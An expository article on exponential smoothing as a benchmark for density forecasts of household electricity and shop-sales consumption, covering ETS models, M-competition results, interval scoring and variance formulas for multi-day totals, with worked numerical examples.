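# Exponential smoothing as a benchmark for density forecasts of consumption

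## Exponential smoothing, consumption data and the purpose of a benchmark

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods for forecasting a series of numbers, such as a household's daily electricity use or a shop's daily sales of one product, from a weighted average of its past values. The latest value gets the most weight, and the weight shrinks by a constant proportion with each step back in time. The methods need little computation, run automatically, and are often at least as accurate as more elaborate ones. Forecasters therefore use them as a benchmark, and anyone who proposes a complex method for consumption data (metered use and purchases by households, firms and shoppers) has to show that it does better.

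Take the question of how much electricity one home will use tomorrow. A point forecast is a single number, say 21 kWh. A density forecast, or predictive distribution, gives a probability to every amount that the home could use. Forecasters often summarise it by its quantiles, the values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. For an imaginary home they might look like this:

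| Probability that use stays below the value | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (kWh) | 9 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 42 |

The mean of this distribution is about 21 kWh, the same as the point forecast. The table also shows that about one such day in twenty should exceed 42 kWh, twice the point forecast, and that high values lie further from the middle than low ones.

Which of these numbers matters depends on the user. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, lists utilities that plan supply, network operators who must judge how close local transformers run to their limits, and households that want to anticipate their bills. A household can budget with the 21, but a transformer operator needs the upper tail. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, points out that a shop manager who sets safety stocks also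 has to know how far demand can spread around its centre.

### Simple exponential smoothing

The simplest member of the family, simple exponential smoothing (SES), tracks one quantity, the current level of the series. After each new observation y(t), the forecaster updates the level:

level(t) = a·y(t) + (1 − a)·level(t−1)

The smoothing parameter a is a number between 0 and 1, and the new level serves as the forecast for the next period. The same rule has another form that is easier to use by hand:

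level(t) = level(t−1) + a·(y(t) − level(t−1))

The bracket holds the error of the last forecast, so the level moves by a fraction a of that error. Suppose that a is 0.2 and that the imaginary home starts from a level of 20 kWh:

| Day | Forecast (old level) | Actual use | Error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | +5 | 21 |
| 2 | 21 | 16 | −5 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | +10 | 22 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
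| 5 | 22 | 17 | −5 | 21 |

The forecast for day 6 is 21 kWh. A 10 kWh jump on day 3 raised the level by only 2 kWh, because most of such a jump is usually noise.

To see where the name comes from, substitute the formula for level(t−1) into the formula for level(t), then do the same for level(t−2), and so on back to the start:

level(t) = a·y(t) + a(1−a)·y(t−1) + a(1−a)²·y(t−2) + … + (1−a)ᵗ·level(0)

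An observation from i periods ago has the weight a(1−a)ⁱ, which declines exponentially. In the example the weights are 0.2 for day 5, 0.16 for day 4, 0.128 for day 3, 0.102 for day 2 and 0.082 for day 1. The remaining 0.328 is the weight of the arbitrary starting level, which falls to about a tenth of one percent after thirty days. The forecaster doesn't have to compute the whole sum, because each update uses only the last level and the newest observation.

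The choice of *a* depends on whether changes in the series are thought to be lasting shifts in its level or passing noise. According to the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing*, a high *a* suits a series whose level keeps shifting, and a low *a* suits a stable level with noise on top. Values up to about 0.2 typically work well for demand. In practice, software sets *a*. The encyclopedic review *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020) reports that it is now standard to estimate both *a* and the starting level by minimising the squared errors of past one-step forecasts.

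SES gives the same forecast for every horizon (the number of periods ahead). The home's forecast is 21 kWh for day 6, day 7 and day 30, because no new observation arrives in between to change the level. Uncertainty grows with the horizon, but the recursion alone does not measure it. The forecaster has to add a statistical model of the errors to get a predictive variance.

### Trend, season and the ETS labels

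In the review *Exponential smoothing*, Gardner (2005) traces the method to Robert G. Brown, a US Navy analyst who built a model for tracking submarines in 1944. In the early 1950s, Brown adapted it to data that arrive period by period and used it to forecast demand for spare parts. Charles Holt, working independently, wrote up methods for trends and seasonal patterns in 1957. Peter Winters tested them on real data in 1960, which is why they are called Holt-Winters methods.

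Holt's extension for a trend also estimates how much the level rises or falls per period, and updates this estimate by the same kind of weighted average with its own smoothing parameter. The forecast then follows a sloping line instead of a flat one. Since few trends continue indefinitely, many forecasters damp the trend so that each step adds less than the one before. A seasonal component works in a similar way. For a weekly cycle, the method keeps a correction for each day of the week and updates the Friday correction after each Friday. The correction may be additive (3 kWh more on Fridays) or multiplicative (6 percent more on Fridays).

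Three letters describe the error, trend and season of the resulting model, so the family is called ETS. N stands for none, A for additive, M for multiplicative and Ad for additive and damped.

| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | A level only: SES with an additive error |
| ETS(A,A,N) | A level and a straight-line trend |
| ETS(A,Ad,N) | A level and a trend that flattens out |
| ETS(A,N,A) | A level and a seasonal pattern of fixed size |
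| ETS(M,N,M) | A level and a seasonal pattern in proportion to it, with errors that also scale with the forecast |

The first letter matters a good deal for a density forecast because, as Gardner notes, additive and multiplicative errors with the same parameters give identical point forecasts but different variances. The letter is also the newest part of the scheme. Exponential smoothing dates from the 1950s, but Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, place the key papers on its statistical framework, which includes prediction intervals and rules for choosing a model, in 1997 and 2002.

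OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* lists nine combinations of trend and season. Including multiplicative trends and both additive and multiplicative errors brings the total to 30 models. AutoETS software fits several of them to a series and keeps the one with the best information criterion, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Considering more models does not guarantee a better choice. The textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing* reports a test on more than 50,000 series in which choosing from eight models gave a lower average scaled error than choosing from all 30 (0.942 against 1.046) and took about a third of the computing time.

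The phrase "exponential smoothing" is therefore ambiguous, and readers of comparisons need to check which method a study ran. *Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explicitly restricts the term to the level-only form. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (2026) uses it for one of its comparison methods, a software function that picks the best of nine ETS models. Many studies follow the second usage. The difference is large on a series with a strong weekly cycle, where SES forecasts a flat line and AutoETS usually finds the cycle. A standard ETS model can track only one cycle, so for half-hourly electricity data, which have a daily and a weekly cycle, forecasters use double seasonal smoothing (HWT), which tracks both.

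### What consumption data look like

Consumption cannot fall below zero, except when solar panels feed power back or shoppers return goods, and it has no practical upper limit from day to day. Its distribution is therefore usually right-skewed, with many modest values and a long tail of large ones. In Neupane's data, for example, which contain 70,718 daily readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, most readings lie between 5 and 50 kWh, none is negative, and the largest is 178 kWh. A symmetric bell curve fits such data badly. If the level is low and the spread wide, part of the curve lies below zero, where no outcome can fall.

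Consumption distributions can have two peaks as well as skew. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting of Residential Loads* (2025), which uses data from the Australian network company Ausgrid, estimated separate distributions for different times of day. The distribution was strongly right-skewed for one group of times and had two peaks for another. Two peaks could arise, for instance, if a heater is on at that hour on some days and off on others. The mean may then lie between the peaks, at a level of consumption that is rare for the household.

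Only 90 readings in the Erbil data are exactly zero, probably because of power cuts or empty homes. Zeros are far more common in shop sales, where a slow-moving product may sell nothing on most days. Its sales then form an intermittent series. If a product sells nothing on six days out of ten, one unit on two days and two units on the other two, its mean daily sales are 0.6 units and its median is zero. A forecaster who minimises the absolute error will forecast zero every day, and one who minimises the squared error will forecast 0.6, although sales are always whole units. Petropoulos and colleagues point out more generally that different error measures favour different summaries of the same distribution. For intermittent series, these summaries are so far apart that a point forecast is of limited use.

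Most consumption also follows the calendar, but how closely varies. Half-hourly meter data roughly repeat every 48 readings (a day) and every 336 (a week). Arora and Taylor (2014), in *Forecasting Electricity Smart Meter Data Using Conditional Kernel Density Estimation*, plot the electricity use of one household and one small firm from Ireland. The household used most in the evening and had much the same pattern all week, while the firm's use was high only during weekday working hours. Daily retail demand often peaks on Fridays and Saturdays and also has a yearly cycle. In Erbil the weekly cycle is weak, with Fridays about 6 percent above average, but the yearly cycle is strong, with January 27 percent above average and July 22 percent below.

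Consumption becomes smoother as more users are added together, because one household's high use partly cancels another's low use when, for example, one cooks a late dinner while the other is out. If homes were alike and independent, the variation of their total, relative to its mean, would fall with the square root of their number, so 100 homes would vary a tenth as much as one. Real homes share the weather and the working day, so some of their variation does not cancel. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (Haben, Arora and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect with Irish meters: the combined profile is fairly smooth above 100 households and becomes increasingly irregular below that. Relative forecast error also often falls as a power of the size of the feeder, the local cable that serves a group of customers. An average feeder has only about 50 households, so its profile is in the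 irregular range.

### Naive forecasts and benchmarks

The crudest way to forecast any of these series is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation. For the imaginary home it gives 17 kWh for day 6. This is the same as SES with a equal to 1, since the new level is then the latest value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point of the last cycle, so next Wednesday's forecast is last Wednesday's use. Where a series has both a weekly and a yearly cycle, *Low-hanging fruit* suggests following the stronger one.

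A benchmark is any method that a researcher runs on the same data, at the same horizons and with the same score as a new method, to compare the two. Any method can serve as a benchmark, including the naive forecast. In a historical review, Kyriazi and Thomakos list the principles behind benchmark methods as simplicity, parsimony, computational efficiency, transparency and reliability on unseen data. Exponential smoothing fits that description and is usually harder to beat than the naive forecast. Arora and Taylor used as benchmarks both a simple method that ignores seasonality and an exponential smoothing method that they call "sophisticated".

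A score means very little without a benchmark. On days 2 to 5 of the worked example, SES missed by 5 kWh on average, which doesn't by itself show whether the forecast was good. The naive forecast missed by 9 kWh on the same days, so SES cut the error by 44 percent, a proportional reduction that researchers call skill. If the naive forecast had missed by 4 kWh, SES would have done worse than the benchmark with the same 5 kWh error. Scores also can't be compared directly across datasets. Median daily use in the Erbil homes ranges from about 7 to about 36 kWh, so an error of 5 kWh is serious in one home and minor in another. Percentage errors do not solve this problem. Given what Haben and colleagues report about feeder size, a low percentage error may reflect a large number of customers rather than the method. The same caution applies to scores for density forecasts such as the CRPS, which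 is in the units of the data.

The choice of benchmark can change whether a forecast appears to improve accuracy. Petropoulos and colleagues reproduce figures from the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid, where accuracy is 100 percent minus the average percentage error. The naive forecast reached 60 percent, the company's statistical forecast 65 percent, and the version that managers had adjusted 62 percent. The managers' version was two points more accurate than the naive forecast but three points less accurate than the statistical forecast they started from. The naive forecast is not always easy to beat either. In a study of eight consumer and industrial businesses that the same review cites, 52 percent of the forecasts failed to do so.

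Petropoulos and colleagues warn that researchers may pick competing methods, data or error measures that exaggerate the benefits of a new method, and that publication bias makes this worse. They ask for comparisons with, at a minimum, naive methods and popular general-purpose ones, including exponential smoothing. A study of consumption data can meet that minimum and still be a weak test. If it compares a new seasonal method with SES on half-hourly meter readings, much of the gain may come simply from modelling the time of day, which SES does not include. An exponential smoothing model with the right cycles would remove that advantage, and any remaining gain would be better evidence for the new method.

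## Why forecasting competitions use exponential smoothing as a reference

In a forecasting competition, the organisers publish the earlier values of many series, withhold the latest ones, and score every entry on how well it forecasts them. Entrants can't choose the data, horizon or score to suit their method, so it is harder for them to make flattering comparisons. The best-known contests are the M competitions, created by Spyros Makridakis. They have included exponential smoothing from the start, first as one of the methods tested and later also as a benchmark for the other entries.

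### The record up to M3

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, describe a dispute that preceded the competitions. In 1979 Makridakis and a co-author, Hibon, told the Royal Statistical Society in London that simple exponential smoothing (SES) had forecast more accurately than ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past forecast errors. In theory this could not happen, because a correct model must forecast best if the future resembles the past. One statistician, Priestley, urged the audience to "resist the temptation to read too much into the results". Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos answer that real series change, and that an elaborate model may fit noise that will not recur.

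The first M competition (M1) repeated the test in 1982 on 1,001 series. SES, applied to seasonally adjusted data, had the lowest average percentage error of all the methods. The organisers scored only point forecasts. A follow-up study, *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, checked the forecast intervals on the same series and found that far more outcomes fell outside them than they should have in theory.

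M3, published in 2000, had 3,003 series, and its entries again included ARIMA models as well as a neural network. The most accurate method in the public domain was a new one called Theta, which turned out to be closely related to SES. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) explain in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that Theta fits a straight line through the series, takes half its slope, and adds that as a steady drift to an SES forecast.

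Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos later ran the same programs on the M1, M3 and M4 data because each contest had used different error measures. The figures below are mean absolute scaled errors, which divide a forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on the past data.

| Method | M1 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA, a weighted combination of standard methods | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
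| Plain average of ETS and ARIMA | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| ETS, chosen automatically | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Theta | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| SES on seasonally adjusted data | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| Naive on seasonally adjusted data | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.44 |

ETS cuts the error of the adjusted naive forecast by 11 to 17 percent, and FFORMA cuts the error of ETS by a further 4 to 8 percent. ETS therefore achieves 63 to 83 percent of the best method's improvement over the naive forecast. The table also shows how much rankings depend on the error measure. SES won M1 on percentage errors but comes next to last on scaled errors for the same data.

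In the abstract of his review *Exponential smoothing*, dated June 2005, between the M3 and M4 competitions, Gardner made the much-quoted remark that it was "still difficult to beat the application of a damped trend to every time series". He was comparing ways to choose a model within the exponential smoothing family. A forecaster with thousands of series can select a separate model for each, as AutoETS does, or give them all a damped trend, which flattens out. On the M1 data and the yearly and quarterly M3 data, using a damped trend for every series was more accurate than selecting models by information criterion. On the monthly M3 data, individual selection was more accurate only at short horizons. Gardner wrote that he could not explain these results.

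The remark therefore does not rule out a win by another kind of method, and it covers only point forecasts. Gardner co-proposed the damped trend in 1985, so outside confirmation is useful. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) provides some through the test mentioned earlier, in which choosing among eight ETS models beat choosing among the full set. The test used monthly series from M1, M3 and M4, and the only trend among the eight models was the additive damped one. But the software still decided whether to include a trend for each series, so the result supports damping more than it supports treating every series the same way.

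### M4 and its prediction intervals

Gardner's review also called for "something like an M-competition for prediction intervals", because nobody had tested the new variance formulas on real data. M4 did this thirteen years later. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, it ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and asked for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports 100,000 series and 61 methods. The series included 48,000 monthly, 24,000 quarterly and 23,000 yearly ones, but only 4,227 daily, 414 hourly and 359 weekly ones.

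The organisers judged the intervals by the mean scaled interval score, for which lower is better. The score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for any outcome that falls outside it. The penalty is 40 times the distance by which the interval missed (2 divided by 0.05, the share of outcomes that should fall outside). Dividing the total by the average absolute error of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on the past data makes it possible to average scores across series in different units.

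Suppose the imaginary home's use changes by an average of 8 kWh from one day to the next, and a forecaster gives an interval of 8 to 48 kWh. If the home uses 45 kWh, the score is the width alone, 40/8 = 5. At 50 kWh, 2 kWh above the interval, it is (40 + 40 × 2)/8 = 15. A narrower interval of 12 to 38 kWh scores 3.25 when use falls inside it but 38.25 on the 45 kWh day, so narrowing the interval improves the overall score only if misses are rare.

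ETS appears in the official interval ranking as a "standard for comparison". Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, reproduce the leading scores for the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which make up 95 percent of M4, and add other standard methods that they ran themselves:

| Method | All three | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
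|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner: smoothing with a neural network | 11.59 | 23.90 | 8.55 | 7.21 |
| Runner-up: FFORMA | 13.40 | 27.48 | 9.38 | 8.66 |
| ETS (fourth place) | 15.03 | 34.90 | 9.45 | 8.30 |
| ARIMA | 18.45 | 46.23 | 11.30 | 8.72 |
| Theta | 18.52 | 44.45 | 11.62 | 9.55 |
| Naive | 23.46 | 56.55 | 14.07 | 12.30 |

The winner's score is 23 percent lower than that of ETS, and the runner-up's is 11 percent lower. Yearly series account for about three quarters of the winner's lead, although they are only a quarter of all the series. On monthly data, the winner's lead over ETS shrinks to 13 percent, and ETS beats the runner-up. Few people forecast household electricity or shop sales from yearly totals, so the overall scores probably overstate how much the leading methods would improve on ETS for consumption data.

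Coverage follows the same pattern. The coverage of the winner's intervals was within 0.4 percentage points of the intended 95 percent, the runner-up's within 1.6 points and that of ETS within 4.0. The gap for ETS was 11.1 points on yearly series but below two points on quarterly and monthly series. Since coverage cannot exceed 100 percent, the yearly gap must be a shortfall, which means that about one yearly outcome in six fell outside its interval instead of the intended one in twenty.

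The runner-up built its intervals from very simple methods, so how it combined them matters for the choice of reference. Wang and colleagues describe an equal average of the limits from the naive, seasonal naive and Theta methods. *Forecasting in social settings* describes a weighted combination, with weights chosen to give the right coverage without making the intervals wider than necessary. The second account is more likely to be right, since Hyndman is an author of that paper and was on the FFORMA team.

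### What the winning entry shows about the method

The winner was Slawek Smyl of the transport company Uber. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes how smoothing formulas like those of Holt and Winters, but without a trend, track the level and seasonal pattern of each series. The program divides the data by both, which leaves values close to one whatever the original units. A neural network with a memory of earlier steps then forecasts the next values of this adjusted series, and the program multiplies the level and season back in. A single training procedure fits one network to many series together and separate smoothing parameters to each series. The final forecast is the average of many runs.

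In the M4 competition, ordinary ETS lost by a wide margin to a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, although both had the same kind of level and seasonal components. The network still arguably depended on exponential smoothing. M4 series came without dates and from many sources, so a shared network could not learn their seasonal patterns effectively. Most of the pure machine-learning entries did worse than the naive forecast on seasonally adjusted data.

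For density forecasts, the intervals matter most. ETS derives its limits from a statistical model of its errors, whereas Smyl's network produced the lower and upper limits directly. The hybrid's lead over ETS therefore combines the effects of at least four changes: a flexible trend, learning across series, directly trained limits and the averaging of many runs. The result doesn't show how much each contributed, but it shows that a component can be useful inside a better method and still produce a beatable forecast alone, which is roughly what one wants from a benchmark.

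### Testing the reasons for the choice

Forecasters usually defend ETS as fast, automatic, reproducible and robust, with few parameters. *Wielding Occam's razor*, by Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, reports that choosing among eight ETS models and computing the intervals took 0.37 seconds per series. An exhaustive search for an ARIMA model took 4.3 seconds at the setting with the most accurate point forecasts, and 255 seconds at the largest setting. A search over just 15 small ARIMA models took only 0.14 seconds and had a slightly lower point error than ETS (0.938 against 0.942), but ETS had the better interval score (8.20 against 8.73). The quality of its intervals is therefore a stronger argument for ETS as a density benchmark than its speed.

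According to the same paper, Walmart has about 2 billion product-and-store pairs. At 0.37 seconds each, one round of forecasts would take a single processor core about 23 years.

Automatic model selection works as long as someone has chosen suitable candidate models. Of the 30 ETS models, 19 are stable enough for routine use, but four of those have a multiplicative trend, which can grow explosively. When the software could choose among all 19, the average interval score over 50,045 series was 2,375, because a few absurd forecasts dominated the average. Without those four models, it was 8.26. The standard function in the statistical language R has excluded multiplicative trends by default since May 2015.

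Reproducibility is good but not perfect, because two programs can set the starting level or limit the parameters differently for the same method. Castle and colleagues computed an average percentage error of 16.72 for Theta forecasts of the yearly M3 series, compared with 16.62 in an earlier published calculation and 16.97 for the original entry. These results differ by up to about 2 percent, while the average of ETS and ARIMA beats ETS by only 2 to 4 percent in the first table above. To claim a gain of this size for a new method, researchers need to run the benchmark with the same software version and settings as the work they cite.

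The claim about few parameters holds for SES, which has one smoothing parameter and a starting level. Gardner notes that a monthly model with a damped trend and seasonality has four parameters and 13 starting values, and the shortest monthly series in M4 has 42 observations. For half-hourly electricity use with a weekly cycle, the seasonal pattern alone would need 336 starting values. In practice, the choice of starting values seems to matter little. Gardner cites a re-examination of the M1 series in which different starting values and fitting criteria hardly changed average accuracy.

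The evidence for robustness is better. At the 95% level, ETS had the lowest interval score of the eight single methods that Wang and colleagues ran, on yearly, quarterly and monthly series. At the 80% level, a naive forecast with drift was slightly better on yearly data, a more elaborate smoothing model on quarterly data and ARIMA on monthly data. ETS still had the best overall score because each of those methods did clearly worse elsewhere. This consistency is useful in a benchmark that is applied to thousands of dissimilar series.

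Gardner's survey of 66 empirical papers supports the same conclusion. He counted only seven in which exponential smoothing failed to give reasonable accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the papers did not set out to compare methods, and Gardner himself judged what was reasonable.

However, robust point forecasts do not guarantee robust intervals. When Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos applied automatic ETS and ARIMA models to the M1 and M3 data, coverage of the 95% intervals fell as low as 76.8% and never exceeded 95%, and ARIMA did particularly badly. They attribute this mainly to the assumption that the chosen model is correct. A new density method can therefore beat ETS just by having wider intervals, even if it captures nothing more about the series.

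### Objections and replies

One objection is that a single ETS model is no longer the best simple method. An early report on the contest by its organisers, also titled *The M4 Competition*, found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The plain average of ETS and ARIMA is easy to compute and had a lower scaled error than ETS on all three datasets above. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* gives a similar result for 756 quarterly M3 series. At eight quarters ahead, the average had a scaled error of 1.75, compared with 1.79 for ARIMA and 1.82 for ETS. Theta alone had a still lower error of 1.62.

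The objection is right about point forecasts, and a study that claims a new state of the art should include such an average. For intervals the case is less clear, because the result depends on which methods are combined. When Wang and colleagues gave eight standard methods equal weight, the interval score was 16.16, worse than the 15.03 of ETS alone. One of the eight was very poor, with a score above 40. Weights that depended on the features of each series brought the score down to 14.16, but Wang and colleagues had to learn them from 80,000 simulated series and, unlike the contestants, had access to the test data. No equally simple combination has yet proved good enough to replace ETS as an interval benchmark. Reporting ETS next to a combination takes little extra effort and lets readers compare results with older studies.

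Another objection is that default settings can make ETS too easy to beat. Castle, Doornik and Hendry found weaknesses even in the M4 organisers' benchmarks, which included SES and Holt's method. The organisers' program checked each series for seasonality with a test that assumed neighbouring values were uncorrelated. Most of the series are strongly correlated from one period to the next, so the test found seasonality too often. The program also never took logarithms, although most of the series need them.

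M4 also treated daily series as having no cycle. This did no harm because the three authors found no weekly pattern in those data, but the same setting would badly weaken a benchmark for shop sales that peak every Friday. A researcher can address all of these faults by stating the model pool, the cycle length and the software version, and by reporting the seasonal naive forecast as a check. If ETS performs worse than the seasonal naive forecast on data with a strong weekly cycle, the most likely explanation is a wrong setting.

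Another objection, which matters most for consumption, is that exponential smoothing uses only past values of the series. It cannot account for a shop's plan to halve a price on Saturday or for a heatwave that is due. Three of the seven failures in Gardner's survey relate to this limitation directly or indirectly. One involved shop scanner data, where the researchers had applied SES to a problem with several interacting variables. Another involved short-term demand for water and gas, where only complex models with several inputs captured all the influences. In the third, on calls to telemarketing centres, ARIMA models did better because they could include special events.

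The M competitions up to M4 do little to show how useful such information is. The organisers removed the names and dates of the series, so nobody could match a series to the weather or a promotion. The data also differ from consumption data in frequency. The software project temporalcv's *Benchmark Results* (2025) reran nine methods on 4,773 of the M4 series. AutoETS came first on quarterly, monthly and weekly data, but the naive forecast won on daily data and ARIMA on hourly data, the frequencies closest to meter readings and shop sales. Practitioners writing in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, on Google's research site, also saw differences between the contest and the problems they worked on.

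A benchmark that uses no outside information helps measure what that information is worth. If a model with temperature data beats ETS by 15 percent, the gain reflects both the temperature data and the more complex method. To separate the two, a researcher can add a second reference that uses the same inputs in a simple way, such as an ETS model with temperature as a regression variable, which the ETS framework allows. If that reference beats plain ETS by 12 percent, most of the improvement came from the temperature data.

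## Turning exponential smoothing into a predictive distribution

The smoothing recursion gives only a point forecast, so forecasters derive the predictive distribution from a statistical model that gives the same point forecasts. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* sets out such models for the whole ETS family.

### A model with one error term

For simple exponential smoothing (SES), the model has two equations:

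y(t) = level(t−1) + e(t)

level(t) = level(t−1) + a·e(t)

In the first equation, use on day t is the previous level plus an unpredictable error. In the second, a fraction a of that error carries over permanently into the level, and the rest affects only that day. This is the updating rule from the earlier worked example, except that the forecast error is now a random quantity. Forecasters usually assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and constant standard deviation s. The level never moves if a is 0, and the series is a random walk if a is 1, because every error is then permanent.

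The same error appears in both equations. An older model, due to Muth, instead gives the level its own random shocks, separate from the daily noise, and SES is the best forecast for that model too. But according to Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing*, researchers could not find models with several errors for the methods with multiplicative seasonality, whereas the single-error form covers them.

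The predictive distribution follows by substitution. Suppose today is day n. Tomorrow's use is level(n) + e(n+1). By the day after, the level has absorbed a share of tomorrow's error, so use is level(n) + a·e(n+1) + e(n+2). For a horizon of h days the pattern is

y(n+h) = level(n) + a·[e(n+1) + … + e(n+h−1)] + e(n+h)

The mean is level(n) at every horizon, which is why the point forecast is flat. The last error has variance s². Each of the h−1 earlier errors contributes a²s², and since the errors are independent, the variances add up:

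variance at horizon h = s²[1 + (h−1)a²]

For a home with a level of 20 kWh, a = 0.3 and s = 4 kWh, the standard deviation one day ahead is 4 kWh. An 80% interval from a normal distribution reaches 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives 20 ± 5.1 kWh. Seven days ahead, the variance is 16 × (1 + 6 × 0.09) = 24.6, the standard deviation is 4.96 kWh, and the interval is 20 ± 6.4 kWh. Thirty days ahead, the interval is 20 ± 9.7 kWh.

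A popular shortcut multiplies s by the square root of the horizon. Gardner calls this wrong because the rule is correct only for a random walk. In the example, it would give a standard deviation of 10.6 kWh at seven days, more than twice the correct figure.

The variance is calculated the same way for the other ETS models, but past errors affect their forecasts differently. If an error changes the forecast for j days later by c(j) times the error, the variance at horizon h is s² times [1 + c(1)² + … + c(h−1)²]. For SES, c(j) is always a. With a trend whose slope also moves by b times each error, c(j) is a + b·j, so the intervals widen faster. If b is 0.05, the seven-day interval in the example grows from ± 6.4 to ± 7.9 kWh. With an additive weekly season, an error also shifts the forecasts for the same weekday in later weeks. Double seasonal smoothing (HWT) adds a similar effect for the time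 of day.

### The variance of a weekly total

Many users need the distribution of a total, such as a week's electricity use or the sales of a product until the next delivery. The mean of the total is the sum of the daily means, so seven days at 20 kWh give 140 kWh. The variance is harder to calculate because an error on one day also affects later days.

Tomorrow's error counts once on the day itself and then adds a share a on each of the six days that follow, so it enters the total with weight 1 + 6a. The next day's error has weight 1 + 5a, and so on down to the last day's error, which has weight 1. Hence

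variance of the seven-day total = s² × [1² + (1+a)² + (1+2a)² + … + (1+6a)²]

With a = 0.3, the squares are 1, 1.69, 2.56, 3.61, 4.84, 6.25 and 7.84, and sum to 27.79. The standard deviation is 4 × √27.79, or about 21 kWh, and the 80% interval is 140 ± 27 kWh.

Suppose the forecaster computes the right variance for each of the seven days but adds them as if the days were independent. The sum is 142 and the standard deviation only 11.9 kWh. The resulting "80%" interval of ± 15.3 kWh would contain the true total about 53 percent of the time. It is too narrow because it ignores the covariances between days. If tomorrow's use is unexpectedly high, the level rises and use will probably be higher all week, so the errors accumulate more than they cancel.

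Snyder, Koehler and Ord (1998), in *Lead Time Demand for Simple Exponential Smoothing*, derived this result in a closed form for any number of days h:

variance of the total = s² × [h + a·h(h−1)·(1 + a(2h−1)/6)]

They were correcting a rule from Brown's 1959 book on inventory control, which multiplies s by √h. Brown's rule holds if a is zero, but then there would be no reason to use exponential smoothing. The table uses their formula for the total and the earlier one for a single day, with s = 4 kWh throughout:

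| Smoothing parameter a | Standard deviation of use on day 7 (kWh) | Standard deviation of the seven-day total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 47.3 |

Even at a = 0.1, which barely affects a single day, the standard deviation of the total is 31 percent above Brown's figure. With a = 0.3 and a seven-day wait for deliveries, a shop that sets its safety stock as a multiple of Brown's figure would hold half the safety stock it needs. The correction takes little computation, since it only replaces √h with another number that depends on a and h.

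### Where the bell curve fails

The variances above do not depend on the shape of the error distribution, but the intervals do. For the home with a mean of 20 kWh and a standard deviation of 4, zero is five standard deviations below the mean, so the normal distribution puts practically no probability below zero. In a smaller home with a mean of 5 kWh and the same standard deviation, zero is only 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so about 11 percent of the probability lies below zero and the 80% interval runs from −0.1 to 10.1 kWh.

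The probability below zero has to come from somewhere, so the rest of the distribution is wrong as well. For right-skewed consumption, a symmetric curve with the correct mean and variance tends to put the median too high and the extreme upper quantiles too low. The table compares four distributions that start from a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4:

| Distribution | Probability below zero | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
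|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11% | −0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| Normal, cut off at zero and rescaled | 0 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Negative binomial (whole units only) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 18 |

The 90% quantiles are nearly the same, so a user who only needs the level that consumption will exceed one day in ten could keep the normal distribution. The 99% quantiles range from 14 to 20, and the normal distribution is useless in the lower tail. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, advises forecasters who assume normality to check it, and lists empirical and resampling methods as alternatives that depend less on a fitted model.

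### Simulated paths and resampled errors

The most general alternative to a formula is to simulate the model many times. For SES, each run starts from today's level and draws a random error. The program adds the error to the level to get tomorrow's use, then moves the level by *a* times the error. It repeats this with a new error for each day until the last day of interest, which gives one possible future. After 10,000 runs, the 10% and 90% quantiles of the simulated values for day 7 form an 80% interval for that day.

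With normal errors, simulation only reproduces the formulas, apart from some random noise. But each run is a complete path, in which high consumption on Monday carries over to Tuesday, so adding up each path and taking quantiles of the sums gives intervals for the total without any algebra. OTexts' *12.5 Prediction intervals for aggregates* does this for six months of Australian gas production. The mean of 10,000 simulated totals was 281.7, against 281.8 for the sum of the six point forecasts, and the 80% interval ran from 263 to 301. Nixtla, which makes forecasting software, also suggests simulated paths for questions such as the probability of a breach. For example, a network operator might want to know how likely a transformer is to exceed its limit at least once next week, which can't be calculated from separate intervals for each day.

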